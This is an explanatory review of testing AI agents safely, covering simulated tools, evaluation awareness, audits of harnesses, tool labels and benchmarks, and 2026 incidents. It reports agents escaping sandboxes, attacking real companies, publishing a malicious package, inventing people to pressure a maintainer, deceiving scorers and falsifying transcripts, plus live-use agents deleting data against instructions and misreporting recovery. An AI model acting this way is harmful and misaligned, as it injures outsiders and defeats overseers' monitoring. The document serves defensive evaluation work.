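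### More convincing simulations

Many attempts to make tests more realistic use Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. In Petri, one language model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the replies to the tested agent's tool calls, so the calls don't reach a real service. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that the auditor sometimes gave agents suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results.

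They replaced the improvised tools with a copy of those in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had the auditor simulate tasks from real work at their own institute. The best of the models they asked identified the simulated version in 62% of pairs, and most did worse than chance. Even with the improved tools, tasks that gave the agent an opportunity to sabotage safety research looked like tests because of the task itself. Similarly, an email from a stranger asking an assistant to empty a bank account is unusual however realistic the simulated bank is.

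Souly and colleagues argue that clues in the task are less of a problem than clues in the tools if the agent gets the same tasks in live use, because it would then be suspicious there too (the case *a* = *b* above). Clues in the task are still a problem for dangerous tasks that agents rarely get outside tests.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds more detailed scenarios and a check that has the auditor rewrite implausible messages and tool replies before the tested model sees them. Kissane and colleagues instead gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and program code to copy from. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two further methods. In the first, the auditor drafts each step several times, and a copy of the tested model criticizes the drafts and picks the one that looks most like real use. In the second, called Dish, the tested model runs inside its real harness while the test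 program intercepts the traffic between the two.

| Method | Measured effect | What containment requires |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the auditor and rewriting scenarios | stated awareness fell by a median of 47.3% in Claude models | nothing new |
| Copying real prompts, tools and code | win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% | no working passwords in the copied material |
| Repeated drafting | win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8 | nothing new |
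| Using the real harness | win rate rose from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8 | no way for the harness to run a real tool if the interception fails |

None of the win rates is close to 50%. When Ahlqvist and colleagues simulated 50 real programming tasks, the best single method had a win rate below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Souly and colleagues had come much closer to 50% with models from 2025. The methods and transcripts differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the drop is consistent with OpenAI's observation that newer models are harder to convince.

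Making one part of a test more realistic may not make the whole test more convincing. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a generator that wrote more realistic user messages but didn't make complete transcripts harder to recognise as tests, because the scenarios were still harmful and the conversations still developed unnaturally. Kissane and colleagues found a similar problem in a scenario where an agent could prevent its own shutdown. Using real prompts and tools left the win rate near 0%, while rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%. Doing both raised it only to 19.3%. For the office assistant, the developer would probably gain more from a believable forged invoice than from a more elaborate simulated bank.

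### What happens to behaviour when the test looks real

If agents behaved well mainly because they recognised tests, more realistic tests should reveal more misbehaviour, but the evidence is mixed. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on programming tasks, even though the tests were much more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw more worrying behaviour from Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash when they used repeated drafting, but less from GPT-5.5. They also mention Gram, a similar auditing system for Google's Gemini agents, in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave brought measured sabotage close to zero.

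These experiments change the test scenarios as well as the agent's belief about whether the tools are real. In the original audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found proof of wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stop and could not reach a human. The realistic versions never created that situation. The Claude models, by contrast, had refused openly harmful requests but went along with harm hidden in routine work. Misbehaviour may therefore fall only because the test no longer includes the situations that prompted it.

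In Anthropic's more realistic scenarios, the opportunity to misbehave came later and was surrounded by ordinary material, and some models missed it. If the developer puts the forged invoice among 300 emails and the assistant never opens it, the sink stays empty even though the assistant hasn't passed the test. The log should show whether the assistant read the invoice.

### Whether safety may depend on belief

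*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* argues that evaluation awareness undermines any conclusions drawn from tests unless evaluators take countermeasures. The countermeasures it recommends include realistic environments. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report describes it as possible that the company's models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

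In *AI pulls back the curtain*, Nadeau discusses examples he collected of models noticing a test without being asked. He knows or suspects that a human would also have found these tests obviously fake. This is a reason to build better tests before concluding that agents can recognize any test. He also accepts that models can pick up subtle clues when asked directly, so better tests may not stay convincing for long.

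A developer who gives an agent access to a real bank can't rely on the agent's beliefs to protect outsiders, because those beliefs are often wrong. This applies both to making sure the agent knows the bank is real and to trusting an agent that seems to know it is in a test to do nothing serious. The models in Hsu and Arnesen's study mentioned an evaluation in up to 23.5% of real cases, and models have also attacked real systems that they took for simulated ones. Anthropic's published principles for Claude, which cheema quotes, include an instruction to behave "as if the consequences may be real" even when it suspects a test. The instruction is sensible, but an agent with real tools may fail to follow it, as with any other instruction.

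In-memory adapters prevent real payments whether or not the agent notices that the tools are fake. The developer can therefore make the simulation's data and behaviour as convincing as possible without weakening containment, as long as the simulation doesn't connect to the real service.

Since no simulation is sure to convince every model, the developer should also measure how much the assistant's behavior depends on whether it believes the simulation. The developer can run the same invoices with a statement that this is a test of careful payment, with a statement that it is a test of speed, and with no statement. If the assistant pays the forged invoice equally often in all three versions, the result is more likely to hold in live use. If the rates differ widely, the developer can't treat any one of them as the rate to expect in live use.

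## Audits of test programs, agent software and published tools

A mislabeled payment tool, a gap in the harness or a scoring rule that counts the wrong thing can undo careful work on adapters and call checks. Several studies from 2026 looked for such faults in existing software, some by examining the software's declarations about itself and others by running it.

### What published tools declare

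When a harness uses other people's tools through the Model Context Protocol, each tool may come with four hints about whether it only reads data, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it contacts outside systems. The hints are advisory, and tool authors may leave them out.

Trofimov and Novikov counted how authors use them. Their snapshot of the official registry, from 27 July 2026, listed 18,688 servers. They excluded about half, which had no remote address, because testing those would have meant running strangers' code. They requested tool lists from the other 9,234 and received at least one tool from 4,838. Nearly all the rest failed to connect. The resulting census covered 98,291 tools, none of which the researchers called.

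One publisher supplies 44,227 of these tools, or 45.0%, and fills in all four hints on every one. That makes labelling look more common than it is among everyone else:

| Share of tools with | All 98,291 tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| at least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| all four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| no hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| a declared destructive operation | 3.1% | 3.2% |

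The largest publisher also reuses one template that describes a tool as read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and open to the outside world. A full set of hints is therefore weak evidence that anyone considered the specific tool.

The census leaves out servers that users install on their own machines. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 of these at random and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying passwords. Only 195 started. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no hints, and on every server with tools, either all of the tools had hints or none did. In a hand-picked set of 24 well-known servers, 41.5% of tools had no hints, so studies of popular servers probably overstate how common hints are.

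Afsar found no fatal error in any of the 2,766 argument schemas, so a call check can use them to reject malformed calls, although a valid schema can still accept arguments it should reject.

### Choosing what to block from the labels

If a harness asked the user for confirmation only before calls to tools that declare a destructive operation, it would ask about roughly 3,000 of the 98,291 tools and run the others immediately. If somebody published `pay_invoice` without hints, the harness would make the payment without asking.

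Most of the other tools may well be harmless, since more than half of the tools in the census are declared read-only. But when a tool has no hints, the harness can't tell whether it is harmless or dangerous. If the harness follows the protocol's defaults, it treats every such tool as possibly destructive. It would then ask for approval for at least 29.1% of the tools (26.0% + 3.1%), or 50.4% without the largest publisher. This is safer, but many of the requests would probably concern tools that only read. Joshi mentions one observation of approval requests for harmless actions pushing people towards a more permissive setting.

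Following the defaults doesn't protect against a false label either. For an assistant with four tools, the developer can read the code and write the labels by hand. For larger collections, *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) presents a program that searches a server's code and tool descriptions for risky abilities, and can run the server in a sandbox. Someone still has to review such findings. According to Afsar, an earlier study of security scanners for these servers manually checked a sample of alerts and confirmed fewer than half of them.

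A review also goes out of date. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of servers on the public internet, confirmed 464 servers in one search and couldn't find 193 of them (41.6%) three days later. Some had presumably gone offline, and the second search may have missed others. Descriptions in the registry change much less. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Afsar, 2026) followed 19,099 servers for about 89 days, and only 8.6% rewrote theirs. But a server can change what its tools do without changing the description. The developer should therefore attach each hand-written label to a fixed version of the tool and reread the code before updating.

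### A harness that fails its own checklist

Careful labels achieve little if the harness handles calls badly. Joshi turned his rules for harnesses into a checklist of 30 items and applied it to the program he had built. Eleven items held, 14 did not, and he left 5 untested. These are some of the items that matter for tool calls:

| Checklist item | Result |
|---|---|
| every call gets exactly one result, matched by identifier | held |
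| the harness logs a call with side effects before running it | held |
| the model can't edit the user's saved permissions | held |
| an abandoned reply leaves no results or running programs behind | did not hold |
| a shell command skips approval only if the harness can interpret it exactly | did not hold |
| no tool can read the user's login credentials | did not hold |
| a forbidden file stays hidden after a rename or behind a link | not tested |

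Joshi was the only judge, so nobody else checked for lenient or mistaken verdicts. The score may also be too harsh. An item fails if any tested part fails, and he based the checklist largely on faults he had met in this program, so it concentrates on the program's weak points. He ran two other harnesses against the list but doesn't report their results. The 14 failures therefore can't be used to estimate how harnesses in general would score.

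A large number of tests is no guarantee. This harness has 1,126 test files, but Joshi reports that some of them failed for a while without anyone noticing, because the engine can run in two ways and the default test command covered only one.

His remedy is to plant small mistakes in a copy of the program, such as a retry limit that is off by one, and see whether any test fails. In one group of tests, three planted mistakes changed the recorded behaviour in 35, 16 and 8 situations, so the recordings revealed all three. The developer of the office assistant could change the call check to allow two payments per reply. If every test still passes, no test covers the limit on payments.

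Tests of a safety measure also have to include ordinary work. One of Joshi's changes hid credential files from the agent and passed a security review that covered only what the change blocked. A later review that included everyday tasks showed that an agent working in a project's subfolder could no longer read a settings file the project needed. He now recommends running a fixed set of ordinary tasks after every security change.

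### The right tool on the wrong record

In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected what agents do inside a harness rather than the harness's source code. They wrote 210 tasks from eight fields, including finance and healthcare, and ran them in ten combinations of model and harness. The tasks used simulated services, and logs that the agents couldn't alter recorded every tool call, every item of data an agent opened and every message between agents.

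The audit scores each combination from 0 to 1 on how well agents respected limits on tools and, separately, limits on data. All ten combinations scored lower on data. Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw did best, with 0.85 for tools and 0.71 for data, while GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex did worst, with 0.36 and 0.14. Agents usually chose a sensible tool and then used it on a record that was irrelevant or off limits.

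A list of permitted tools can't catch this mistake, because `pay_invoice` is on the office assistant's list whether the assistant pays INV-17 or somebody else's invoice. The harness has to check the arguments against what the user approved, as it does when every payment needs an operation identifier.

A model's behaviour also depended on its harness, but no harness was better for every model. Claude Opus 4.6 respected limits more often in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, with average scores of 0.43 and 0.34. GPT-5.4 scored higher in OpenClaw (0.53) than in Codex (0.34), where it took many more actions and so had more chances to exceed its limits.

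The highest overall score, which combines safety with task completion, is 0.41 in the results table, although the text gives 0.32 as the best. GPT-5.4 judged some parts of that score, but fixed rules identified the violations, so the comparison between tools and data doesn't depend on a model's opinion.

### A file reader outside the sandbox

A test program can have the same kind of gap as a harness. *SaltBench* (Hickey, 2026) measures how many more resources a coding agent needs to write a formal specification and verify its code than to program in the ordinary way. The paper describes a sandbox that was supposed to keep the agents away from passwords and the test program's own files. Before the runs, a probe tried to read such files and the sandbox blocked it, so the test program treated the files as protected.

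The probe had read the files through the shell and a program it started, both of which ran inside the sandbox. The agent also had a file-reading tool that ran in the harness's own process, outside the sandbox. In the runs Hickey had scored by then, nothing stopped that tool from opening the forbidden files. Similarly, a `pay_invoice` tool in the main process can reach the bank even though the agent's container has no network.

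Hickey tested a repair by putting a recognisable piece of text, called a canary, in a forbidden file. Without the repair, the agent read the file and the canary appeared in its final message, which shows that the test can detect a leak. With the repair, which added 132 rules for the file tool, the agent reported that it couldn't read the file, and the canary appeared nowhere in the transcript.

A search of the code for the program that checked the agents' proofs revealed a second fault. A comment in the code said that the program ran in a sandbox, but the search found no code for a sandbox.

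Hickey also checked whether agents had used the gap. In 278 runs from one part of the project, no agent pointed its file tool at a forbidden path. In a separate trial, one agent did, but the file didn't exist. If the 278 runs were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.1% (at 95% confidence), which would mean about eight attempts to read forbidden files in 750 similar runs.

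### Scores that measure something else

Even when containment works, the test program can produce a wrong result about what the agent did. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) examines an unnamed benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in the material an agent reads. Of its 43 attacks, 39 never reached the agent, because the program inserted the attacker's text only if the description of where to put it matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise, the program ran the case without the text and gave no warning.

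If an attack never reaches the agent, it can't succeed, so a correct scorer would count the run as safe and make the agent look better than it is. Another fault in this benchmark made the agent look worse. The scorer reported a successful attack whenever the agent used a tool that the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's task required that tool. An office assistant that ignored a forged invoice and correctly paid INV-17 would count as compromised, because paying either invoice requires `pay_invoice`.

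Shaw scored 258 recorded attack runs under two rules. 56 attacks (21.7%) succeeded when only the tool's name had to match the attacker's goal, and 3 (1.2%) succeeded when the arguments had to match too.

The benchmark had also reported that attacks on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, succeeded 62.8% of the time. In Shaw's repaired version, the model read the planted text in 41 of 43 cases and never followed the instructions in it. This doesn't show that the model is safe, because zero successes in 43 attacks is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 8%, and Shaw didn't adapt the attacks to get past particular defences.

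The benchmark also counted some failures against defences that hadn't caused them. If a task failed because the simulated environment lacked a file it needed, the program recorded that the defence had refused a legitimate request, so even agents with no defence appeared to refuse legitimate work. Nobody could have discovered any of this from the published results, because the program saved only percentages, not individual calls.

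Shaw studied only one benchmark, which is weak evidence of how common such faults are. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) studied four well-known ones. Three experts reviewed complete records of 496 tasks, and the researchers compared the experts' verdicts with the official ones.

| Benchmark | How it reaches a verdict | Official verdicts the experts rejected |
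|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | compares databases and checks statements in the answer | 11 of 112 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | a language model checks the answer's claims | 12 of 89 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | compares calls and simulated state | 40 of 200 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | a language model judges the run | 29 of 95 (30.5%) |
| All four | | 92 of 496 (18.5%) |

Each benchmark ran with only one model, and another model might trigger more or fewer of these errors. In τ²-Bench, 8 of the 11 wrong verdicts failed an agent that had done the task, and 3 passed one that hadn't. In one of those 3, a user asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without starting a return. The database stayed unchanged, and the agent passed because the benchmark didn't require the return itself.

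The same could happen in the simulated office if the assistant is supposed to reject a forged invoice and warn the user. A test that only checks whether the balance is still 2,000 euros would pass an assistant that did nothing, so the test must also check for the warning.

Verdicts from a language model can also change from one run to the next. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same LiveMCPBench set-up 23 times and got scores between 57.9% and 76.8%. The judge writes new criteria for each task in every run, but the agent also behaves differently each time, so the judge accounts for only part of the spread.

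A high score on a benchmark may also cover less variety than the number of tasks suggests. Afsar found that 6,002 of the 8,726 tool descriptions in BFCL v4 were exact repeats. Of the remaining descriptions, 16.7% closely resembled another, compared with 2.8% among real published tools. Not every artificial collection has so many near-copies. UltraTool, another benchmark, had hardly any after exact repeats were removed.

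*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 16,560 problem reports and requests from 57 programs for testing machine-learning models, most of them not specific to agents. Missing checks on input accounted for 17.2% and scoring errors for 8.3%. Scoring errors are probably more common than that, because a wrong score that looks plausible is easy to miss and so may go unreported. Only 22.8% of the programs calculate how uncertain a score is.

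### Checks before the model runs

Shaw's repaired program refuses to start if a test case can't measure what it is supposed to measure. For a forged invoice in the simulated office, the checks would look like this:

```
check_case(case):
    the forged invoice is in the simulated inbox
    the user's task requires opening that message
    the attacker's goal names an existing tool and existing data
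    the user's task is possible with the tools and data supplied
    if any of these is false: stop and report the case
```

Without the third check, the scorer could look for a call to `send_money` when the tool is named `pay_invoice`. The assistant could then pay the forged invoice in every run and still get a perfect safety score. Shaw doesn't report any goals with this error in the audited benchmark, where the measured errors mostly exaggerated the danger, but renaming a tool could easily cause it.

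These checks can't tell whether the scorer recognises a payment to the attacker when it sees one. For that, the developer can replace the model with short scripts whose correct verdicts are known:

| Script | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| pays the forged invoice | attack succeeded |
| pays INV-17 and nothing else | attack failed, task completed |
| does nothing | attack failed, task not completed |

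The second script would have shown that the benchmark bases its verdicts on tool names, and the third would catch a test that gives credit for doing nothing. Joshi similarly proposes testing a harness with a scripted model that follows every instruction planted in the text it reads.

Shaw's program also saves each call with its arguments and result, together with the rule that decides whether the attack succeeded. If the rule is wrong, the developer can correct it and score the old runs again without paying for new ones.

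Vaghasiya and colleagues propose their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas. Code checks the simulated state, and a language model judges only matters such as the quality of a message. The model can't overrule a failed check. The benchmark's verdict matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases and was too strict in the other 19. The tasks differ from those in the four audited benchmarks, so the higher agreement may be partly because the cases were easier to judge.

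### From a fault to harm in use

An inspection can show that a fault exists, but the harm depends on how often the fault occurs in real use. Suppose a harness runs half-written calls from interrupted replies. If one reply in 1,000 breaks off, and one in 50 of those breaks off during a payment, the fault causes one wrong payment per 50,000 replies. A firm that pays ten invoices a month might never see one, but a payment company would see them every day. None of these audits measures such rates in live use.

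The tool census has the same limit, because it counts tools and not calls. The 3.1% of tools that declare a destructive operation could receive almost none of the calls or a large share of them. The census also doesn't show how many labels are false, since that would require reading the code or calling the tools. Trofimov and Novikov point out that a tool can also be safer than its labels suggest. For example, a payment tool may recognise and ignore repeated requests even though its hints don't indicate this.

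## Incidents in testing and in live use

In July and August 2026, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI each disclosed that AI agents had acted against outside companies or people during cybersecurity tests. These tests measure how well a model can break into computer systems, so the agents have to run programs and attack machines on a network. The testers also switch off the filters that would block such work in a released product, so containment depends mainly on the network.

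### A network that should have been closed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the network open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner whose test environment was being used, had noticed.

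The harm differed between the three incidents. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and it reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems, one of which leaked credentials that the model used to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't detected anything.

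Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is weak evidence of what an agent does when it has open network access but can't reach its intended target, as happened in some of these runs. The first search was also incomplete. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records as well as downloading them. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

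Anthropic also changed its explanation in the later assessment. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the models, which seemed to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. It now thinks the models reasoned with a bias towards that belief and were reckless. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the tool results from its run one at a time, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1% of the time.

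Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company now asks of outside testers. Cyber tests should run without internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that every task has a solution. Prompts should state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions of the environment ("You do not have internet access"), since a description may be false.

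An instruction alone would still be a weak boundary. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came right before its next action, but in only 40% when three turns of its own work came in between.

### Internet access by design

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents needed to download tools, and that a test of maximum capability should give them what a capable human attacker would have. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, inside virtual machines that kept the agents out of its other systems. However, little limited what the agents could do on the internet, and in 10 runs they took 19 actions outside the task that targeted real people and organisations.

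Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says several attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

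AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The test itself had no live monitoring. A faulty prompt had also made the task appear unsolvable within its limits to some agents, though others with correct instructions exceeded those limits too. AISI now requires a justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable.

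AISI was one of two outside testers that reported such cases on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). METR (2026), which also tests frontier models, reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### A package service that became the way out

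OpenAI reports that in July, its agents in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym got onto the internet by exploiting flaws in an internal package service. The agents had no direct internet connection and used the service to install software without contacting public sites. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on its live infrastructure, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

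Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Checking before a run that each task is solvable, as Shaw's repaired test program does, would have removed much of the pressure on agents to look for another way to complete their tasks.

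OpenAI had several chances to intervene. Agents had been leaving notes for one another in the package service since May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the service this way, but the on-call responders advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. It repaired the flaw it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but agents still shared a complicated service that could itself reach the internet, and they found another way out within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the report as an account of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

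*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could deceive it. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They didn't check OpenAI's own report or assess its remedies.

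Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, by making it appear that a different command had run, but OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Either way, a tester should keep at least one record of each run out of the agent's reach. The simulated office's sink meets this requirement as long as the assistant has no shell on the same machine.

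OpenAI has since removed the package service from the affected research environment. It now runs high-risk code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, and a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning can page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI claims that this monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI later required its strictest safeguards for all cyber-related work and for Astra, a newer model. Many workloads remained paused until they met this standard.

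### What simulated tools could have replaced

In-memory adapters couldn't have replaced the main part of any of these tests, because the tester has to run a program to find out whether a model can break into it. A simulated shell that returned "access granted" would show only that the model had tried, and a language model generating the replies might return a success message for an attack that could never work.

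They could still have replaced some of the surroundings. Mythos 5 published its package because a document in the exercise mentioned that the fictional company's staff would install a package with that name. A simulated registry on the closed network could have accepted the upload and passed it to the fictional company's machines. The model could then have carried out its whole plan without any outsider receiving the package. In the AISI test, a local copy of the tools the agents needed would have removed one reason for opening the network, but the tester would have had to guess in advance which tools to include.

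One of the early warnings at OpenAI came in May, during training, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It couldn't open them without internet access, so it tried to get out of the sandbox through the package service. An in-memory adapter containing those files would have made the task solvable without a connection.

Simulated tools can also show whether a model is willing to act outside its permitted scope, rather than whether it has the skill to do so. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by leaving that scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model expressed the correct belief that at least part of the situation was fake. The program simulating the environment was also trying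 to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. The gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is therefore more informative than any single rate.

### Whether a call check would have stopped the attacks

Several of the new safeguards are call checks in which a model, rather than a fixed rule, decides whether a call may run. Anthropic retrospectively tested the classifier in Claude Code that reviews proposed actions before they run. It would have blocked two of the first three incidents and mostly failed on the one involving the internal research model. According to preliminary experiments, OpenAI's equivalent would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it was tried on. Both companies were testing their own products against incidents they already knew about, so the results are probably optimistic.

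General anti-hacking filters would have stopped all three of Anthropic's incidents, but they would also have stopped the tests. They flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet. In a cyber test, permitted and forbidden attacks may use the same commands and differ only in their targets.

The check therefore has to examine the destination of each connection. A harness can't do this reliably by reading shell commands, because a program the agent has written may contact addresses that don't appear in the command. A firewall outside the agent's machine can compare every connection with a list of permitted addresses. In Anthropic's tests, a correct list would have blocked every connection to the companies that were attacked. In OpenAI's tests, the list would have included the package service, so the firewall would also have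 had to restrict that service's own connections.

A check should work without relying on the agent's explanation of what it is doing, as a firewall does. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's mistaken reasoning that the registry was simulated.

### Deleted data in live use

The best-known failures of agents in ordinary use involve deleted data. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, reported that a Replit programming agent had wiped his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent also told him, wrongly, that the data couldn't be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development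 databases from live ones.

A call check that required Lemkin's confirmation for every destructive database command would have stopped this, provided that it identified the command as destructive. Separate databases are safer because they don't depend on identifying such commands. The agent works on a copy, and its changes don't reach the live data until somebody applies them.

In the same month, the product manager Anuraag Gupta described losing files to Gemini CLI, Google's agent for running commands on a user's computer. He had asked it to move some files into a new folder. By his analysis, the command to create the folder failed, the agent continued as if it had worked, and each file it then tried to move overwrote the previous one.

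A check for unknown, malformed or repeated calls would have let all of these commands through, since each was a valid request to move a different file. Kovalenko and Redchych's rule that an agent must read the relevant data before changing them would have helped, because checking the disk would have shown that the folder didn't exist. Staging the changes on a copy of the files would also have helped, because Gupta could have seen that most of the files were missing before he accepted the result.

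A case from February 2026 resembles the office assistant more closely. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote that OpenClaw had started deleting emails from her inbox although she had told it to ask first. The same setup had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness had to condense the conversation, and it lost her instruction in the process.

If the harness itself had required confirmation for deletions, the rule would have survived, because it wouldn't have been part of the conversation. A staged deletion, which puts messages in a folder and removes them a week later, would have given her time to recover them. A test on a simulated inbox with a dozen messages would have missed this failure, because the harness would never have had to condense anything, so the developer should fill the simulated inbox with as many messages as real users have.

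These are the users' own accounts, and they don't show how often such losses happen. None involves a duplicated payment or email, so the evidence for operation identifiers still comes mainly from experiments.

### Raising realism in stages

Testers can use the measures adopted after the 2026 incidents in sequence, giving an agent a more realistic environment only when they can't answer their question with a safer test.

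| Stage | What the agent can reach | What the test can show | What must hold first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated services | in-memory adapters or invented replies | whether the agent tries to go out of bounds | no tool has a real client or runs code |
| Closed, monitored network | real programs on machines the tester owns | whether its attacks work | supervised escape attempts have failed; every task is solvable |
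| Approved outside targets | named systems whose owners have agreed | how it copes with systems the tester didn't build | the firewall admits only those systems; a monitor can stop the run |

Anthropic's new practices roughly match the second stage. Ideally, the model makes its supervised attempts to escape inside a second sandbox, so that a successful escape doesn't lead straight to the internet. For tests that need internet access, Anthropic wants to work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope. This is close to the third stage, but it doesn't require the owners of outside systems to have agreed.

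Good behaviour at one stage isn't enough to justify moving an agent to the next. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the incidents, and the company had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed real and simulated clues and had no solution within the exercise's scope. The decision to move on should depend on whether the next stage's barriers would hold if the agent misbehaved.

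The third stage needs particular care with anything an agent can publish. Mythos 5 had no information that the security company existed when it uploaded the package, and the company's systems installed it automatically. An agreement with the intended target doesn't protect other people who download the same file. Public registries should therefore stay off the list, and a simulated registry should replace them.

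An outside reviewer could help decide when a test is ready for the next stage, because the company running it may be in a hurry to release the model. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees would have access to its internal systems. They can publish assessments of risks and incidents without approval, subject to limited redactions. The arrangement doesn't give METR a veto over tests.

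The main objection to closed tests is that they understate what a model can do. An agent may fail because it can't download a tool that any real attacker would have, and the developer may then release the model with safeguards that are too weak. This was part of AISI's reason for allowing internet access. The objection is serious because these tests are meant to show how dangerous a model could be.

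Open access, however, can inflate the score. OpenAI's agents used the internet to look for answers and for ways to deceive the scorer, so a high score wouldn't have shown that they could find and exploit the flaws in the test. To find out how much a closed network lowers the score, a tester can run the same tasks with and without a fixed collection of tools copied into the sandbox. If the tools make a large difference, the tester can add more before considering an outside connection.
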